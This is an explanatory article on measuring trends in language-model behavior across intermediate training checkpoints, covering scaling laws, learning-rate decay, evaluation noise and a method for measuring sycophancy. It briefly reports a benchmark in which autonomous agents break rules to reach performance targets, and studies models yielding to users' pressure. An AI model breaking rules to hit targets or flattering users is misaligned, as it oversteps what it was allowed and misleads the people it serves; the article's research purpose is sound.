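# Using intermediate training checkpoints as data points for trends in AI behavior

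## Checkpoints, training runs and the shortage of model generations

A checkpoint is a copy of a language model's parameters saved during training. Most developers publish only the finished model, if they publish anything, but a few also release checkpoints, including the developers of the open model families Pythia and OLMo. Researchers now measure these checkpoints alongside finished models, mostly because checkpoints are more numerous. A researcher studying whether language models are becoming more truthful, or more likely to flatter their users, will find only a handful of comparable finished models from any one developer, while a single training run can supply a hundred checkpoints or more. Whether checkpoints can substitute for the missing models depends on what the trend is meant to show and on what happens during training.

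### How developers train a language model

A language model takes text as input and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are the units that software splits text into before the model processes it, typically words or pieces of words. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns input into probabilities. Small research models have tens of millions of parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions. At the start of training the parameters are random, so the predictions are useless.

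Training improves a model's parameters by repeating a loop. The training program runs a batch of text through the model, takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the tokens. This is called the cross-entropy loss, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives it in *nats*, meaning that the logarithm is the natural one. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69; if it gives one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The program then works out which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, and moves them all a little in that direction. One such update is a training step, and the learning rate sets how large the move is. Developers usually vary the learning rate over a run on a schedule that in most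 cases ends with a decay toward zero. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) used about 2.1 million tokens per step and 143,000 steps, or some 300 billion tokens for each model.

Next-token training on a large corpus, called pretraining, is only the first stage. Later stages differ between developers, but OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a fair example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes its training in unusual detail. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training continued on 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, along with some instructions and worked reasoning. A phase of 50 or 100 billion tokens on long documents then let the model handle longer texts.

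The next stage was post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example requests with good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and the updates make answers like those more probable. The team post-trained the same OLMo 3 base in several ways. One produced a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, another produced a model that answers directly, and a third went straight to RL without SFT or DPO.

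The recipe is everything the developer decides about training, including the architecture, data, optimizer settings and stages. A training run is one execution of the recipe from one starting point, and the seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. A lineage is the path from the first pretraining checkpoint through the later stages to one released model. OLMo 3 therefore has several lineages that share their early checkpoints.

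### Why checkpoints exist

Developers save checkpoints mainly because training is long and machines fail. Pretraining the larger OLMo 3 model took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, and Ettinger and colleagues include time lost to crashes and restarts in those figures. Without a saved checkpoint, a crash would send the run back to the beginning. Training software saves the optimizer's state along with the parameters, because the optimizer (the algorithm that computes the updates) carries running averages from one step to the next and needs them to resume properly. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo Automodel*, the manual for one such package, describes automatic links to the latest checkpoint, for resuming, and to the one with the lowest loss on held-out validation text, which need not be the last.

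Checkpoints also connect the stages of training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, mid-training starts from the last pretraining checkpoint, including its optimizer state. SFT then starts from the end of mid-training, DPO from the final SFT model, and RL from the final DPO model. The study's runs saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in mid-training and SFT, every 500 in DPO and every 200 in RL. These intervals suit engineering needs, and developers generally don't choose when to save checkpoints with sampling in mind. Pythia, which its developers built for research, is an exception.

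### A handful of generations

Someone who works only with finished models has fewer data points. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests an older and a newer version of each of nine commercial and open product lines, in 40 scenarios where an agent can reach a performance target by breaking a rule. The rate of serious violations fell in five of the lines and rose in four. Only two of the nine changes were distinguishable from sampling noise, and both were increases, of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. This is good evidence for comparing those particular versions, but it provides only two points per line for estimating a trend. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so these data can't show how much a product line scatters around its own trend.

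A third or fourth model generation helps less than one might hope. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) followed Llama and Qwen models across generations and found that refusals and harmful compliance varied less within a family than between families. The difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, either for refusals of harmless prompts (p = 0.07) or for harmful compliance (p = 0.14). They attribute this to the small number of generations per family.

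Cost is the obvious reason for the shortage. Developing the larger OLMo 3 reasoning model took 1,024 GPUs about 56 days. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, and the model is modest by commercial standards. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) note in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers can typically afford to train their large models only once. Successive generations also tend to differ in data, architecture and post-training together, so even with many generations it would be hard to attribute a trend to any one of these changes.

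Researchers can get around the shortage by pooling models from many developers. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) built scaling laws from about 100 public models, on the premise that model families differ only in how efficiently they convert training compute into capability. Researchers can also use checkpoints, which provide far more data points. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, roughly 25 for each released model. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) collected loss measurements for 1.9 million training steps from 485 models. The paper defines each checkpoint of a run as a separate model. This is harmless as a convention, but it can lead readers to think that 1.9 million models were trained separately,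 when the number is 485.

### What varies along a run and what varies across sizes

A formula makes plain which part of the missing information checkpoints can provide. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with a scaling law of the form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. Natural text is not fully predictable, and no amount of training removes that uncertainty. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters: even with perfect training, a model of finite size falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the penalty for stopping after D tokens, that is, for a finite number of updates on a finite sample of text. The constants E, A, B, α and β come out of the fit.

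Now take the checkpoints of one pretraining run. Its number of parameters, call it N₀, never changes, so the formula reduces to

L(N₀, D) = (E + A/N₀^α) + B/D^β

and everything in the brackets is a single constant. Checkpoints trace out the last term. With β = 0.3, to take a round figure for illustration, each doubling of the tokens removes about 19 percent of that term, and ten doublings leave an eighth of it. The loss sinks toward a floor, and a good series of checkpoints can locate the floor. It cannot divide the floor into E and A/N₀^α, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. The run therefore contains no information about A or α, which are the constants one needs in order to say how much a larger model would improve matters. A thousand more checkpoints would not help.

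A size suite, a set of models of different sizes trained by the same recipe, has the opposite gap. If all its finished models were trained on the same number of tokens D₀, then E + B/D₀^β is constant and only A/N^α varies. Only a suite with checkpoints at every size covers variation in both size and tokens. Choshen and colleagues use the same reasoning to predict a model's final loss from its own early checkpoints. The size term is constant for a single model, so they need to extrapolate only in tokens.

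The formula can mislead for two reasons when applied to checkpoints. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to completed runs, and a checkpoint from the middle of a long run usually has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ended at the same number of tokens. D also counts tokens without regard to their content. *How2Everything* (2026), a benchmark of practical how-to procedures, shows how much this can matter. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 0.06 early in pretraining, 1.59 at the end of pretraining about 1.9 million steps later, 6.39 after mid-training and 5.96 after post-training. The change of data in mid-training therefore raised the score more than all of pretraining after the first measurement. Anyone who fitted a curve through all these checkpoints would mistake the effect of a change in recipe for the effect of more training. The 7-billion-parameter model had reached 10.43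 by the end of pretraining, which could not be foreseen from the smaller model's pretraining checkpoints.

### Three questions behind one trend

Suppose a score rises steadily over the 154 published checkpoints of one Pythia model. The curve could be used as evidence of how this run developed, how runs with the same recipe develop, or how the next generation of models will behave. People easily move from one of these questions to another, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly between them.

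Every checkpoint is direct evidence about the history of the run. If the score jumped between step 40,000 and step 41,000, the remaining doubt is about measurement, since the test may have had too few questions or the wording of the prompt may have happened to suit one checkpoint better than the other. More checkpoints would show more precisely when the jump happened.

Claims about a training procedure need evidence from more than one run. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish between an artifact, the particular model that was tested, and the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, they trained BERT, an earlier language model from Google, 25 times, changing only the random initial parameters and the order of the data. They also released 140 intermediate checkpoints, 28 from each of five runs, which provide only five examples of how BERT training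 proceeds. Choshen and colleagues estimate that loss varies unpredictably by up to 4 percent between initializations, about as much as the smallest effects for which researchers adopt a design change. Because neighboring checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, saving them more often does little to make up for the lack of a second run.

Predicting the next generation of models requires extrapolating even further. A developer who follows the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues will increase N and D in equal proportion, but N stays fixed during a single run, so the run's checkpoints miss at least half of the change. The developer will probably change the recipe too, which changes the constants in the scaling law. When Choshen and colleagues compared fitted laws across model families, they often found dramatic differences in all five constants. Such choices affect behavior that depends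 on post-training more than they affect loss. Al Hasan and Biswas found refusal habits stable across the generations they tested, but they say their data cannot establish whether this will last, since it depends on developers keeping the same post-training objectives. Using checkpoints to predict future models therefore requires assuming that the changes a model undergoes during training resemble the changes from one generation to the next. Size suites can partly test that assumption, but the checkpoints of a single run cannot.

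The 154 checkpoints therefore provide 154 observations of a single training run, but only one observation of a training recipe. Strictly speaking, they provide no observations of change from one model generation to the next.

### The case for studying training as a process

A more ambitious argument for checkpoints does not depend on the shortage of finished models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that the finished model is the wrong object of study. They call models "snapshots of time-evolving processes" and say that a science of AI should explain why training produces a behavior instead of describing the behavior afterwards and patching it. One of their examples of a patch involves the image generator DALL-E 2, which produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI appended words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which left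 the bias in the model.

They propose to measure progress toward such a science by three abilities of increasing difficulty: predicting a property of a model before its run ends, intervening in a run that is heading toward an undesirable result, and designing a procedure that reliably yields the properties one wants. They don't consider prediction enough, because one can fit a curve to past runs and forecast well without knowing what drives it, which is the kind of opaque success they argue against. They also point out that tracing a behavior back to training examples answers a different question depending on whether one holds the actual run fixed or considers reshuffling the data and training again with the same recipe, and that published work often confuses the two.

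Biderman and colleagues answer several groups of opponents, including engineers who see no need for theory while systems keep improving, skeptics who think neural networks are too complicated for it, and safety researchers who want to reduce harm now. They concede to the safety researchers that short-term fixes are often necessary, but argue that recurring failures such as jailbreaks result from relying on them. This argument seems too quick, because the brittleness of a patch does not show that a theory of training would have produced something sturdier, and there are few examples yet of a theory doing so. Stella Biderman, the first author, also led the work on Pythia, so she has reason to think well of checkpoints.

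The most relevant evidence in the 2026 paper concerns memorization, the verbatim reproduction of training text. The paper cites earlier work in which partly trained checkpoints of a large model were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the finished large model would memorize. The researchers still judged those forecasts insufficient, and the 2026 paper lists predicting which particular sequences a model will memorize as an open problem. It describes prediction as routine only for loss.

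## Choosing runs, checkpoints and measurements

Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is still the most orderly collection of public checkpoints. Several newer families offer checkpoints from far longer runs: OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, and K2 Horizon from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi.

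Other collections let researchers measure how much runs differ. In 2025 Oskar van der Wal and colleagues released PolyPythias, which retrains the smaller Pythia models with new seeds. DataDecide, by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, covers 25 training corpora. For *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model twenty times, changing the initial parameters in ten runs and the data order in the other ten.

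### What is public

| Models | Checkpoints per run | Pretraining tokens | Stages with checkpoints | Repeated pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 8 sizes, 70M to 12B | 154 published | 300 billion | Pretraining | None in the original suite |
| PolyPythias, 5 sizes, 14M to 410M | 154 published | 300 billion | Pretraining | 9 new seeds per size |
| DataDecide, up to 1B | Varies with size | Up to 100 billion | Pretraining | 25 corpora, 3 seeds |
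| *Signal and Noise* runs, 1B | About 160 | About 100 billion | Pretraining | 10 initializations, 10 data orders |
| OLMo 2, 1B / 7B / 13B / 32B | 85 / 43 / 35 / 40 measured | 4 to 6 trillion | Pretraining to RL | None |
| OLMo 3, 7B / 32B | 63 / 40 measured before post-training | 5.93 / 5.50 trillion | Pretraining to RL | None |
| OLMo Hybrid, 7B | No total on the model card | 5.50 trillion | Pretraining to long documents, plus SFT and DPO models | None |
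| Apertus v1, 8B / 70B | 33 / 10 measured | 15 trillion | Pretraining to SFT | None |
| SmolLM3, 3B | 134 measured | 11 trillion | Pretraining to post-training | None |
| K2 Horizon, 3.7B / 7B | 68 / 33 measured | Not on the model card | Pretraining, mid-training, part of post-training | None |

Counts marked "published" come from the developer, and those marked "measured" are the number of checkpoints Huang and Cai used in their study of sycophancy. They skipped some public checkpoints and counted identical weights once, so the measured counts are minimums. For the newer Apertus v1.5, they measured 21 checkpoints at 8 billion parameters and only 4 at 70 billion.

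The K2 row will probably grow. In September, MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Horizon, a set of six fully open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, but the intermediate checkpoints are coming out more slowly than the finished models. IFM's model card *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* lists that model's intermediate checkpoints as available, while its cards *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* and *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B* list theirs as still to come.

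A checkpoint's name can be misleading about where it falls in training. In the OLMo Hybrid repository, the step count restarts with each stage, so "stage2-step2000" is 2,000 steps into mid-training, after 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. According to Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, the developers ran mid-training twice and merged the two resulting models before training on long documents, so the checkpoints after the merge do not continue either mid-training run. Huang and Cai found pairs of names that pointed to the same weights, and treating each name as a separate checkpoint would count one observation twice.

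Two models with the same family name may not belong to the same size suite. Ai2 trained the 7B and 32B OLMo 3 models on different data mixes, and trained the 7B model on more tokens. OLMo Hybrid differs from OLMo 3 7B in three ways: it replaces attention with a different mechanism in three quarters of the layers, uses a learning-rate schedule with a different shape, and uses the 32B model's data mix. If a behavior developed differently in the two 7B runs, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

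It also helps to check what a "base" model was trained on. Ai2's mid-training mix contains 6 percent instruction data and 8 percent worked reasoning. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an earlier IFM model whose developers added reasoning and tool use throughout training. A behavior that appears before post-training in such a run may still come from examples of an assistant answering a user.

### What Pythia's shared data order can show

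Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia size on the same text in the same order, with the same number of tokens per step. At step 40,000, the 70-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models have therefore trained on the same 84 billion tokens. If only the larger one shows some behavior at that step, a difference in training data can't explain it. The developers also published software that reconstructs any batch, so a researcher who sees a jump between two checkpoints can look up the text the model trained on in between.

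The peak learning rate falls from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest. The parameter counts in the models' names include embeddings, the tables that translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers. Biderman and colleagues advise leaving embeddings out of the count. The largest model is about 170 times the size of the smallest with embeddings and about 600 times without them, so the slope of a trend fitted against size depends on which count the researcher uses.

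All eight model sizes train on the data in the same order, so they share any accident in that order. Biderman and colleagues found that after about 65,000 steps, the three models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose terms were frequent in the training data. All three were training on the same batches at the time, so their agreement doesn't show whether the change depends on the amount of training or on something in that stretch of text. Finding out would require training the models again on shuffled data.

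Pythia includes a second version of each model, trained on the corpus with near-duplicates removed. These models are a poor substitute for a reshuffled run, because the mixture of text and the amount of repetition change along with the order. The deduplicated corpus has only 207 billion tokens, so each model goes through it about one and a half times.

### Seeds, data order and corpora

PolyPythias fills part of this gap. Counting the original run, it provides ten runs at each of five model sizes, enough to check whether a curve from one run is typical. Each new seed changes both the initial parameters and the data order, so the spread among the ten runs reflects their combined effect and doesn't show how much each contributes. The largest models have 410 million parameters, so the runs can't be used to study behaviors that appear only in larger models.

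Heineman and colleagues trained twenty runs that separate the effects of data order and initialization, though only for models with 1 billion parameters. If a behavior varied widely among the ten data orders but little among the ten initializations, the next step would be to study how the order of the training text affects it.

Researchers can use DataDecide to see how far a trend depends on the training data, because its models share a design but were trained on 25 corpora that differ in source and filtering. A tendency that grew with training on all 25 would be hard to attribute to one corpus, though it could still be a peculiarity of the shared design. Researchers who want to make a claim about language models in general should probably add at least one run from a different developer. That run will differ in so many ways that the comparison can only support or undermine the trend, not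 explain it.

### Spacing the checkpoints

Pythia's developers saved checkpoints on two schedules. They saved the random initial parameters and ten early checkpoints, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. They then saved one every 1,000 steps, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The first 11 checkpoints cover about the first billion training tokens, and the other 143 cover the remaining 299 billion.

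Even spacing puts most of the observations late in training. Half of Pythia's 143 evenly spaced checkpoints fall after step 71,500, in the last doubling of the token count, while a single interval covers the doubling from step 1,000 to step 2,000. An unweighted fit to all of them therefore mostly describes the flattest stretch of the loss curve. Using steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 128,000, plus the final checkpoint, gives each doubling about the same weight and needs only nine evaluations.

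Logarithmic spacing can miss events late in a run. In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Nicolini, Staiano and colleagues (2024) examined the parameters of Pythia's output layer at its 143 evenly spaced checkpoints. The values spread out gradually and then separated into two groups, at about step 80,000 in the 70-million-parameter model and about step 105,000 in the 160-million-parameter model. With checkpoints only at steps 64,000 and 128,000, the two models would have seemed to change at the same time. Even spacing can miss events early in a run. Huang and Cai cite a study of OLMo 2 in which a hint from the user began to sway the model's answers within a few billion tokens, a point that Pythia reaches by its second or third evenly spaced checkpoint.

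A sensible procedure is to measure logarithmically spaced checkpoints first, then add more wherever the score changes. The added checkpoints help show when the change happened, but they shouldn't get full weight in the trend, because the researcher chose them for being close to a change.

Comparing runs requires a common set of token counts. This is easy with Pythia because the batch size never varies, but elsewhere a step in one run may contain several times as many tokens as a step in another. The safest method is to convert every checkpoint to cumulative tokens, including tokens from earlier stages, then choose the token counts and take the checkpoint nearest to each one from every run. Matching by the fraction of training completed is usually wrong for this purpose, because halfway through training a Pythia model has trained on 150 billion tokens and OLMo 3 7B on almost 3 trillion.

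Researchers need a separate rule for whether to include the earliest checkpoints. Choshen and colleagues found that leaving them out improved the fit of loss forecasts. For behavior, the decision should depend on whether the model can do the test at all, and larger models may reach that point after fewer tokens than smaller ones. Researchers should fix the rule before looking at the trend, since dropping the first two or three points can turn a U-shaped curve into a steady rise. The checkpoint at step 0 is worth measuring even if it is left out of the analysis. A model with random parameters has learned nothing, so if it appears to have a tendency, the test has a flaw, such as always listing the same answer first.

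### More checkpoints, more runs or more questions

Evaluation takes computing time, and a researcher has to decide where to spend it. Suppose the quantity of interest is the average score late in training. With R runs, C checkpoints from each and I test questions, the same ones throughout, the variance of the estimate is roughly

σ²_run/R + σ²_checkpoint/(R·C) + σ²_question/I

The first term comes from differences between runs, the second from fluctuation between checkpoints of one run, and the third from the choice of questions. Adding checkpoints shrinks only the second term, and shrinks it less than the formula implies if neighboring checkpoints fluctuate together.

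As an invented but plausible example, suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs and 1 point between checkpoints, and the model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly. One checkpoint from one run then gives a standard error of 2.7 points. Three separate changes would each reduce it: using ten checkpoints to 2.6, using ten times as many questions to 2.3, and using four runs with one checkpoint each to 1.9. A developer would have to pay for three more training runs to get that last improvement, but someone who uses PolyPythias only has to download them. In a comparison of two checkpoints on the same questions, much of the third term cancels, so extra questions help even less.

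Heineman and colleagues measured the second term. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between repeated runs, with an R² of 0.82 for different initializations and 0.86 for different data orders. They conclude that measuring checkpoint noise is an alternative to training with many seeds that takes little compute. This is reasonable for choosing a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are equally large. The correlation across benchmarks would be just as high if runs differed by three times as much as checkpoints did.

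One study used 60-million-parameter models to predict which of two corpora would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by the average of 30 benchmarks. Averaging neighboring checkpoints at the end of training, for both the small and the large models, raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9 to 71.3 percent.

On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, the 16 subjects where differences between models stood out most from the noise gave more reliable predictions than the full exam did. Faulty questions may be part of the reason: of the 20 subjects in which at least 5 percent of the questions had errors, half were among the 20 noisiest by the same measure. A study of trends that selects questions this way has to select them using different runs from the ones it reports on. Otherwise, the clear trends it finds will partly be a result of having kept the questions that showed clear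 trends.

### Testing a model that cannot follow instructions

A base model, which has not gone through post-training, may respond to a question by answering it, writing more questions, or continuing as if the text were an exam paper. A test designed for a finished assistant would score most of these responses as failures. Huang and Cai's study covers both kinds of model, and its method is a useful example to follow.

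Each trial begins with a short story and the question of whether the narrator acted wrongly or acceptably. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then disagrees, and the model gives a second verdict. Every checkpoint gets the exchange as plain text with the labels "User" and "Assistant", which a base model can continue. If the researchers switched to the developer's chat format when post-training begins, a change in the verdicts could come from the new format rather than the training. Huang and Cai found that, for some base models, the questions on which the model yielded most under one format had almost nothing in common with the questions on which it yielded most under the other.

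They score the second verdict by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible words, "wrong" and "acceptable". This works even if the model would be unlikely to produce either word in a free reply, and it detects a shift from 10 to 30 percent, which a count of final answers would often miss. Heineman and colleagues saw a similar benefit on ordinary benchmarks when they replaced the share of correct answers with bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the correct answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. On a set of mathematics problems, the signal-to-noise ratio for 1-billion-parameter models rose from 1.9 to about 88. But for two question-answering benchmarks, forecasts of a larger model's score became much worse.

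Comparing the probabilities of two words does not quite measure what a model would write. When Huang and Cai sampled replies about factual claims from partly post-trained models, the replies' correlation with the probability measure ranged from 0.42 to 0.92. It makes sense to check this measure by sampling replies at a few checkpoints, and to record the total probability of the two words. If "wrong" and "acceptable" have a total probability of one in ten thousand, the ratio between them may mean very little.

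They also screen for comprehension. Each checkpoint judges 102 stories, half clearly wrong and half clearly acceptable. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong story gets a stronger "wrong" verdict than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5, and they require 0.8. For checkpoints added later, they also test negation. A model might follow the statement "I'm fairly confident this was acceptable" only because reading "acceptable" makes it more likely to produce that word next. A checkpoint therefore fails if "not acceptable" also pushes it toward "acceptable".

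The last safeguard is a control without pressure, in which the user neutrally mentions having looked at the question again. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's main pretraining stage, the model abandoned the verdict attributed to it in 46 percent of these trials. When the user expressed an opposing opinion instead, the figure was about 70 percent. Without the control, we would mistakenly attribute all 70 percent to pressure from the user, which accounts for only about 24 points.

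### When comprehension looks like a tendency

The neutral control can't remove the effect of growing comprehension, which is easiest to see in a simple model. Suppose that a model understands a fraction c of the questions and guesses on the rest. On the questions it understands, it sides with the user with probability t. The measured rate of siding with the user is then

m = c·t + (1 − c)/2

If the tendency t stays at 0.8 throughout training, the measured rate is 0.56 early on, when c is 0.2, and 0.77 later, when c has reached 0.9. A plot of these rates would make the model look steadily more eager to please, although it has only learned to read the question. Subtracting a neutral baseline of 0.5 leaves 0.06 and 0.27, which makes the proportional increase look even larger.

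Questions with known answers make it possible to correct for this. If the model understands a fraction c of them and gets all of those and half of the others right, its accuracy a equals (1 + c)/2, so c = 2a − 1. The two checkpoints in the example would have accuracies of 0.60 and 0.95. Dividing the original measurement's excess over one half by c gives 0.06/0.2 and 0.27/0.9, both equal to 0.3, so the apparent trend disappears.

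The correction assumes that a model which understands the clear stories also understands the ones in the test, along with the user's objection. It also magnifies errors when comprehension is low. An error of 0.02 in m becomes an error of 0.10 in t at the first checkpoint but only 0.02 at the second, which is a good reason to exclude checkpoints with very low comprehension. A pass mark alone doesn't solve the problem, because a model may have just reached 0.8 and its comprehension may keep improving for the rest of the run. The researcher should plot the behavior against comprehension as well as against tokens, and be suspicious of any tendency that rises only when comprehension does.

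## How the learning-rate schedule distorts a trend across checkpoints

The learning rate, like growing comprehension, can produce a trend that has little to do with the behavior under study. Developers lower it over the course of nearly every run, and the loss falls when they do. A late checkpoint has therefore trained on more text than an early one, and its learning rate is lower. Anyone who plots a score against training tokens attributes the effects of both differences to the text.

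### Why loss falls when the learning rate falls

Each training step uses a batch of text that is a small sample of the corpus, so the estimate of which direction lowers the loss is partly noise. The update adds that noise to the parameters, and a higher learning rate adds more of it.

A model with a single parameter is enough to show the effect. Let θ be the parameter's distance from its best value, and let the loss above the minimum be hθ²/2, where h is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises on either side. The true gradient is hθ, and the batch adds a random error ε with variance σ². With learning rate η, one step changes θ to

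θ − η(hθ + ε) = (1 − ηh)θ − ηε

The first term pulls the parameter toward its best value, and the second pushes it away. After many steps the two effects balance, and the variance v of θ satisfies v = (1 − ηh)²v + η²σ², which gives v ≈ ησ²/(2h) when ηh is small. The average loss above the minimum is hv/2, or about ησ²/4.

The parameter keeps fluctuating around its best value, which adds extra loss proportional to the learning rate. More training at the same rate does not reduce this extra loss, but cutting the rate to a tenth reduces it to a tenth. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, derive the same proportionality for a quadratic loss with many parameters, though they caution that real networks are more complicated.

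A low rate from the start would make training very slow. Each step shrinks the distance to the best value by the fraction ηh, so in directions where the curvature h is small, training at a tenth of the learning rate η takes about ten times as many steps. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, compare the loss to a playground slide. The model moves down the slide while swinging between the side walls. A high rate moves it down faster, and lowering the rate makes the swings smaller.

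*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele et al., 2024) reports the loss at points on the straight line between a model's parameters before and after its learning rate fell. The loss decreased smoothly from the earlier parameters to the later ones, which suggests that the model was already near a low point in the loss and settled into it.

### A checkpoint at 40 billion tokens and a model trained for 40 billion

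Most developers begin with a warmup, a short phase in which the learning rate climbs from zero to its peak. For the rest of the run, the usual choice has been cosine decay. If a run has T steps and the rate ends at a tenth of its peak η_max, the rate at step t, leaving out warmup, is

η_t = η_max · (0.55 + 0.45·cos(πt/T))

The learning rate depends on t/T, the fraction of the planned run completed, so the planned length affects the rate at every step. At 40 billion tokens, a run planned for 160 billion is a quarter of the way through, and its rate is still 87 percent of the peak. A run planned for 40 billion has just finished, and its rate has fallen to 10 percent of the peak. The two models may have trained on the same text, but the one from the longer run is still fluctuating widely.

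The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run, then lowers it, typically over the last 10 to 20 percent of steps. A checkpoint from the constant phase doesn't depend on how long the developer planned to train.

Cosine decay spreads the extra improvement from lowering the learning rate over most of the curve, where it is hard to separate from the benefit of training on more text. Hägele and colleagues warn against extending such a curve past the end of the run, because the late improvement came from a decay that has finished by then. With WSD, the loss drops sharply near the end, and a researcher who didn't know the schedule could mistake the drop for a sudden advance in ability.

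### The EvoLM comparison

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested the difference directly. They compared 1-billion-parameter models trained to completion on 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They scored each model on six multiple-choice tasks, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 worked problems and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Greedy accuracy is the share of problems the model solves when it always picks the most probable token, and Pass@16 is the share for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is right.

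| Model | Multiple choice | Level 1, greedy | Level 1, Pass@16 | Level 2, greedy | Level 2, Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run, 20B tokens | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| Checkpoint at 20B | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| Complete run, 40B tokens | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| Checkpoint at 40B | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

The checkpoints score lower than the complete runs in every column. On Level 1, greedy accuracy falls from 2.52 to 1.37 between the checkpoints but rises from 2.75 to 2.97 between the complete runs, so a researcher with only the checkpoints would conclude that more training had made the model worse at mathematics. Multiple-choice scores rise by 2.99 points between the checkpoints and by 2.95 between the complete runs, so the checkpoints show that trend accurately, although they understate the scores themselves by about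 a third of a point.

The reversal is weak evidence. Out of the 437 Level 1 problems in MATH's test set, the greedy scores correspond to 11 and then 6 correct answers for the checkpoints, and 12 and then 13 for the complete runs. A few lucky guesses could account for the reversal, and on Level 2, greedy accuracy rises between the checkpoints. The gap in Pass@16 is much more convincing. At 40 billion tokens, the complete run's model solved about 78 of the Level 1 problems and the checkpoint solved 41. Qi and colleagues report standard errors over four seeds for their main results but none for this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain in a second set of runs.

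The peak learning rate during fine-tuning was 0.00001, about a twentieth of the rate at the two checkpoints. Fine-tuning therefore also involved a steep drop in the learning rate, though it was brief and used different data. As a result, the MATH scores reflect both what each model had learned before fine-tuning and how well it responded to fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the checkpoints' lack of learning-rate decay and to data repetition, which only the complete runs would have had. But their settings list a single pass over a corpus of about 1.3 trillion tokens, so it is hard to see why a 20-billion-token run would repeat any data. Another possible cause is warmup, which took up the first tenth of each run. In the longest run it lasted 16 billion tokens, so the 20-billion-token checkpoint had spent most of its training below the peak rate. The complete 20-billion-token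 run, by contrast, finished warmup after 2 billion tokens.

### How much decay matters for scaling laws

The question of whether mid-run losses can stand in for final ones arose from a disagreement about how large to make models. Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* recommended that, with ten times the computing budget, a developer make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the number of training tokens should grow by the same factor, a little over three.

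Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that a model partway through a cosine decay planned for 130 billion tokens has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ends at that point. Using these intermediate losses therefore makes short training look less effective than it is, and makes larger models look like a better use of computing. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size with four schedule lengths. The runs that reached the lowest loss for a given amount of computing were always in the last 15 percent of their schedule.

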